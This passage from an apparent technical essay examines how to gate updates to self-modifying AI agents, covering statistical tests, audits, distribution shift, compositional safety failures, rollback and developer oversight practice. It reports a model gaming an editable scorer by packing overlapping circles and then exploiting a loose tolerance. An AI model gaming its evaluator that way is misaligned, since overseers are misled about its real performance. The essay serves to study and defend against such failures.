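2. Freeze the candidate. Save a copy of everything the update would change, along with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the copy does.
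3. Write the test's number and error level in the record before running it.
4. Run the test and log the outcome, including rejections, crashes and abandoned tests.
5. If the candidate passes, install the saved copy and check its hash.
6. At intervals fixed in advance, compare the installed version with the original on an audit set, which neither the proposer nor the gate ever uses.

If a system can influence its evaluator, its score may rise while its real performance doesn't. In *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let a small model, Qwen3-8B, edit the program that scored its work. One task was to pack circles into a square, and the initial scorer didn't check whether circles overlapped or stuck out of the square. The model exploited this to score 35.46, but a second evaluator, which the model couldn't edit, gave the same packing zero. The best valid packing in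 the study scored about 2.64.

The system compared the two evaluators at the end of each training phase. It accepted an edit to the scorer only if the edit resolved more of the recorded disagreements without breaking cases that already worked. The first accepted edit added the missing checks. The new scorer still tolerated overlaps of up to 10^−8, although the task allowed only 10^−12, and the model exploited that too before a second edit fixed it. A system can therefore help write its own tests if a fixed evaluator determines which edits are accepted. But both repairs came after the model had exploited the fault, and a scorer that agrees with the fixed evaluator on past cases may still have other faults.

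Xu took some simple precautions. One engineering check rejects any edit to files outside the harness. The reference answers and grading tests enter the agent's environment only after the agent has finished, and a script then searches the records for signs of cheating.

Freezing the candidate matters even with an anytime-valid test. If an engineer fixes a bug in the candidate halfway through a betting test, a pass shows only that at least one of the two versions is better than the incumbent, and that version may be the one the engineer replaced.

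If nobody writes down the error level before a test, people can choose one that suits the result. Suppose the tenth test in a run gives a p-value of 0.3%. Under the open-ended schedule with a 5% budget, the tenth level is 0.045%, so the candidate fails. But if the team decides afterwards that seven of the earlier tests were only pilots, it can call this the third test, whose level is 0.42%, and the candidate passes.

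Incomplete logs can make a candidate look better than the incumbent when the two are equally good. Suppose each version solves half of all tasks when a run completes, but one run in ten crashes because of a server fault and counts as a failure. If someone reruns only the candidate's crashed runs until they complete, the candidate scores 50% and the incumbent 45%. Rerunning crashed runs is fine if the rule is the same for both versions and doesn't depend on the score.

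A good log can also expose a false success. Sengupta tested each algorithm in a self-modifying coding agent separately on the same 52 software problems. With only the statistical gate on, the agent solved 36, the most in the comparison, while a control with every algorithm off solved 29. But the log showed that the gate had accepted no edits, so both runs had used the same configuration and the seven extra successes were luck.

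A difference between the installed system and the tested one can be hard to notice. The harness's hash may match even though the company that hosts the underlying model has updated it under the same name. A designer who can't freeze the model should at least rerun a fixed set of tasks regularly and, if the score jumps or drops sharply without explanation, treat the system as a new, untested version.

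The audit fails if its results influence later candidates. If a team sees a decline and asks the proposer to fix the audit tasks that went wrong, those tasks become development data and the next audit needs new ones. The number of tasks also limits how small a change the audit can detect. With 2,000 tasks and two versions that differ on a quarter of them, the standard error is about 1.1 points, so the audit would easily confirm a five-point gain but could miss a one-point decline. An audit that can only trigger a review uses none of the error budget for acceptances, although frequent audits will cause some false alarms.

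### When an update changes the tasks

An update that was correctly accepted can become harmful later if the test data stop representing the tasks that the system meets. Suppose 80% of a system's tasks are short and 20% are long, and it solves 90% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones, or 80% overall. An update raises the rate for short tasks to 93% and lowers the rate for long tasks to 34%. The overall score rises to 81.2%, so the update passes the test. If users later bring equal numbers of short and long tasks, the new version solves 63.5% of them, while the old one would have solved 65%.

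An update can itself cause such a shift. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) gives the example of doctors who change their decisions as they come to trust or distrust an algorithm, which changes later patient data. The approval policies for medical software described earlier control their error rates only if the data distribution stays the same.

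Feng's alternative, called L2A ("learning to approve"), limits the average loss over a run instead of the number of false acceptances. It runs several approval strategies side by side. One approves every update immediately, another tests each update, and a third never uses any model. After each new batch of labelled data, L2A multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where λ sets the learning speed, and rescales the weights so they add up to one. The deployed system combines the strategies' choices according to these weights.

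In the simulations, λ was about 1.6. At that speed, if one strategy's loss is 0.2 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other falls by 27% in one step and by 96% in ten.

The strategy that never uses a model *abstains* on every case, which might mean leaving the decision to a doctor, and incurs a fixed loss δ each time. If every available model starts to perform badly, the weight moves towards abstaining. Feng proves that the expected average loss stays below δ plus a chosen margin ε, even if the developer and the patient population both react to earlier approvals. The proof assumes a known limit on how much any model's loss can change between recent steps and the present one.

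This guarantee is weak. In the simulations, ε was 0.6 × δ, so the guarantee allowed an average loss 60% higher than the loss from abstaining every time. It limits the damage from using the models but doesn't ensure that using them is better than abstaining.

The simulated results were better than the guarantee. Each run had 50 steps, with 75 labelled cases per step. In one setting, the population shifted whenever a repeated hypothesis test approved a new model, which made the approved model do worse than abstaining. The repeated test did badly in that setting but well when the population was stable, and a more cautious method did the opposite. A version of L2A with 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four settings.

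Feng also tested L2A on real data. On a decade of intensive-care records, the loss of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly update without a test gave the lowest average loss, about 0.075, and L2A's was close to 0.08. When predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews, a fixed model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about ten years. Repeated testing did best, and L2A did almost as well.

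Performance can still decline when conditions change, even if the gate rejects every update, because the gate guarantees only that no accepted update makes performance worse. L2A can respond to the decline, but it needs correct labels for every batch of new cases, and a coding agent's users rarely supply those labels.

Sengupta's design, SEA, keeps the error budget and tries to correct the test for the shift that an edit causes. The gate runs both versions on the same tasks and calculates:

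lower bound on the gain − ε × distance between the two versions' rewards

In this formula, ε stands for how strongly a change in the system alters the conditions it meets. The distance is the average amount the candidate's rewards would have to move for their distribution to match the incumbent's. Suppose the candidate's average reward is ten points higher than the incumbent's, the lower bound on its gain is six points, the distance is ten points, and ε is 0.3. The corrected bound is then 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. The gate accepts an edit if the corrected bound is above a small negative tolerance, so bio-creep is still possible. A separate check widens the margin of error when the incumbent's rewards show a trend over time.

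The correction has two weaknesses. First, the distance can never be smaller than the difference in average reward, so with ε at 1 or above, the corrected bound can never be positive, however good the edit is. Second, both versions run on the same tasks, so the distance doesn't reflect changes in which tasks users bring. ε is meant to cover those changes, but the designer has to guess its value. Sengupta acknowledges that no method estimates ε during a run with a guarantee on the estimate.

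The statistical components come from published proofs, but Sengupta leaves open whether their combination is safe when the system proposes its own edits. The experiments don't settle this, because the full runs left out the slow gate and the gate-only run accepted no edits.

### Changes that are unsafe only in combination

Two changes can each be safe alone but cause harm together. Suppose an edit to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and an edit to its memory adds the details of one account. Neither edit alone gives Bob access, because he needs both permission and the account details from the agent. After both edits, he can get into the account.

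Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such cases with updates to memory, prompts, skills and tools. Published self-improvement methods produced the updates, and none was designed to be harmful. For each user request and pair of updates, the researchers ran the agent (built on Qwen3-32B) with neither update, with each alone, and with both. They kept a case only if the original harness was safe and the agent could still do the task safely with each update alone. They counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates, and they checked its actions to confirm that the combination caused the violation.

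They then tested sets of three updates, this time requiring every single update and every pair to be safe first.

| Benchmark | Cases with two updates | Unsafe only together | Cases with three updates | Unsafe only with all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | too few to analyse | |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

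These figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is. All the AgentDojo cases used variants of one request, to calculate a refund, and drew on one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool. A few bad combinations could account for most of the 22 failures. Zhang and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how often such failures occur in deployed systems.

A gate gives some protection if it tests every candidate as a complete system, with all earlier changes in place. The run-level guarantee then covers combinations of changes as far as they affect the declared score. But the test can still miss a combination if no test task activates all its parts. SHE, the method described earlier that re-evaluates the whole harness, let through 6 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo and 5 of the 19 on Agent Security Bench.

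Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten stored items in each of three components, there are 1,300 ways to combine one item from each of two or three components. Adding one item creates 120 new combinations.

Zhang and colleagues instead check combinations while the agent works. Their monitor records which combinations of items might interact, based on past runs and a language model's predictions. When all the items in a recorded combination become active, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. The monitor checked between a fifth and a third of actions and left 2 failures on AgentDojo, none on Agent-SafetyBench and 1 on Agent Security Bench. It added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 80 to 140 seconds for checking every action.

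The safety check used the same criterion that the researchers used to count violations. In real use, a developer would have to write that criterion, and the check would probably do worse if the criterion is imperfect.

### Undoing a bad change

When an audit finds a harmful change, the obvious remedy is to *roll back* to the version before it. How disruptive this is depends on how many changes the system has accepted since the harmful one.

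Suppose a system accepts four changes a day, its developer audits it once a week, and each audit has a 50% chance of catching a particular fault. The first audit after a faulty change comes half a week later on average. Because audits can miss the fault, catching it takes another week on average. The system therefore runs with the fault for an average of 10.5 days, during which it accepts 42 more changes. The table gives the average number of additional changes for other rates, with the same 50% chance per audit.

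| Changes accepted per day | Daily audit | Weekly audit | Audit every 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 45 |
| 4 | 6 | 42 | 180 |
| 20 | 30 | 210 | 900 |

Suppose the bad change lowered the score by two points and the 42 later changes raised it by 0.1 points each, or 4.2 in total. Restoring the old version removes all 43 changes and lowers the score by 2.2 points. If the fault is only an ordinary loss of performance, a full rollback is therefore worse than leaving it in place.

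Removing only the bad change would be better if it worked, but it produces an untested combination of changes. The 42 later changes all passed their tests with the bad change present, and some may fix problems it caused or depend on code it added. The version without the bad change is therefore a new candidate, and the gate should test it like any other, with its own share of the error budget.

A fault in the gate or the evaluator is more serious, because if the bad change affected how the gate judges candidates, the guarantee no longer covers the 42 acceptances. The developer then has to return to the last version accepted before the fault and retest any later changes that seem worth keeping. This is much easier if the log contains a frozen copy of every candidate.

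More frequent audits can't remove the whole delay when the harm is rare. If a fault does damage once in 10,000 tasks and the system handles 1,000 tasks a day, the first damage occurs after ten days on average. Even if a monitor catches that damage immediately, the system in the example has accepted 40 more changes by then. A rollback also doesn't undo what the system has already done. A fault that deletes a user's files once in 1,000 tasks would delete about ten users' files during the 10.5-day delay.

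Limiting the number of changes between audits is a simple precaution. A cap of ten acceptances a week would cut the average number of changes made on top of a bad one from 42 to 15. The developer could also keep the last audited version running on a small share of live tasks. Comparing the two versions under present conditions would help identify shifts in the tasks as well as faults.

### What regulators and developers do

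Medical regulators have gone furthest in agreeing on changes in advance. The 2019 FDA proposal behind the approval policies described earlier asked manufacturers for two documents, one listing the types of change they planned and the other explaining how they would keep the device safe and effective after each change. Feng notes that it gave no specific guidelines for designing the test that each update must pass.

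Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022, under the name *predetermined change control plan*. In its final guidance of December 2024 on such plans for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The assessment should also cover how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect, a question Zhang and colleagues raise for agents. A change outside the plan generally needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

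For a self-modifying system, the equivalent would be a list of the components it may edit and the kinds of edit it may make. Such a plan limits the proposer as well as the gate. But someone must predict which changes will be useful, and an agent that writes its own tools is valuable partly because it finds changes nobody predicted.

AI developers organise their checks around the stages of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and that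 a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. In the rollback example, however, nearly all the delay comes before anyone knows there is a reason to give the order.

OpenAI also wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, complete arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI. A safety case could include an error budget as one part of its argument, and it can also cover what the budget leaves out, such as containment and incident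 response.

No AI developer appears to publish a cumulative error budget across model versions. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* says the company won't deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The company makes this judgement for one model at a time. If each judgement had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in ten releases would be 18%, and the standard doesn't account for this increase.

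A risk budget that covers all versions would also need a stable definition of harm. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Revising the criteria was sensible, but the risk from earlier versions would still count toward the total even if each revision started a new budget.

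Outside organisations have begun auditing AI developers, but they can't publish everything they find. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that are to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. METR had already done similar work at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them relied on redacted evidence, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

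METR's main finding suggests that developers may have to make these decisions more often. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on a capability index are growing 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4.

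The estimate measures progress, which a developer could speed up by making larger changes rather than more of them. But if the number of decisions doubles from 100 to 200 a year, at a risk of 0.1% each, the yearly chance of accepting at least one harmful change rises from 9.5% to 18%. Keeping it at 9.5% would require halving the risk of each decision, which takes more evidence per test, with less time to collect it.

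Faster progress also makes any delay in recognising a problem more harmful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15. At twice the earlier rate, a developer makes as much progress in 16 weeks as it used to make in 32.
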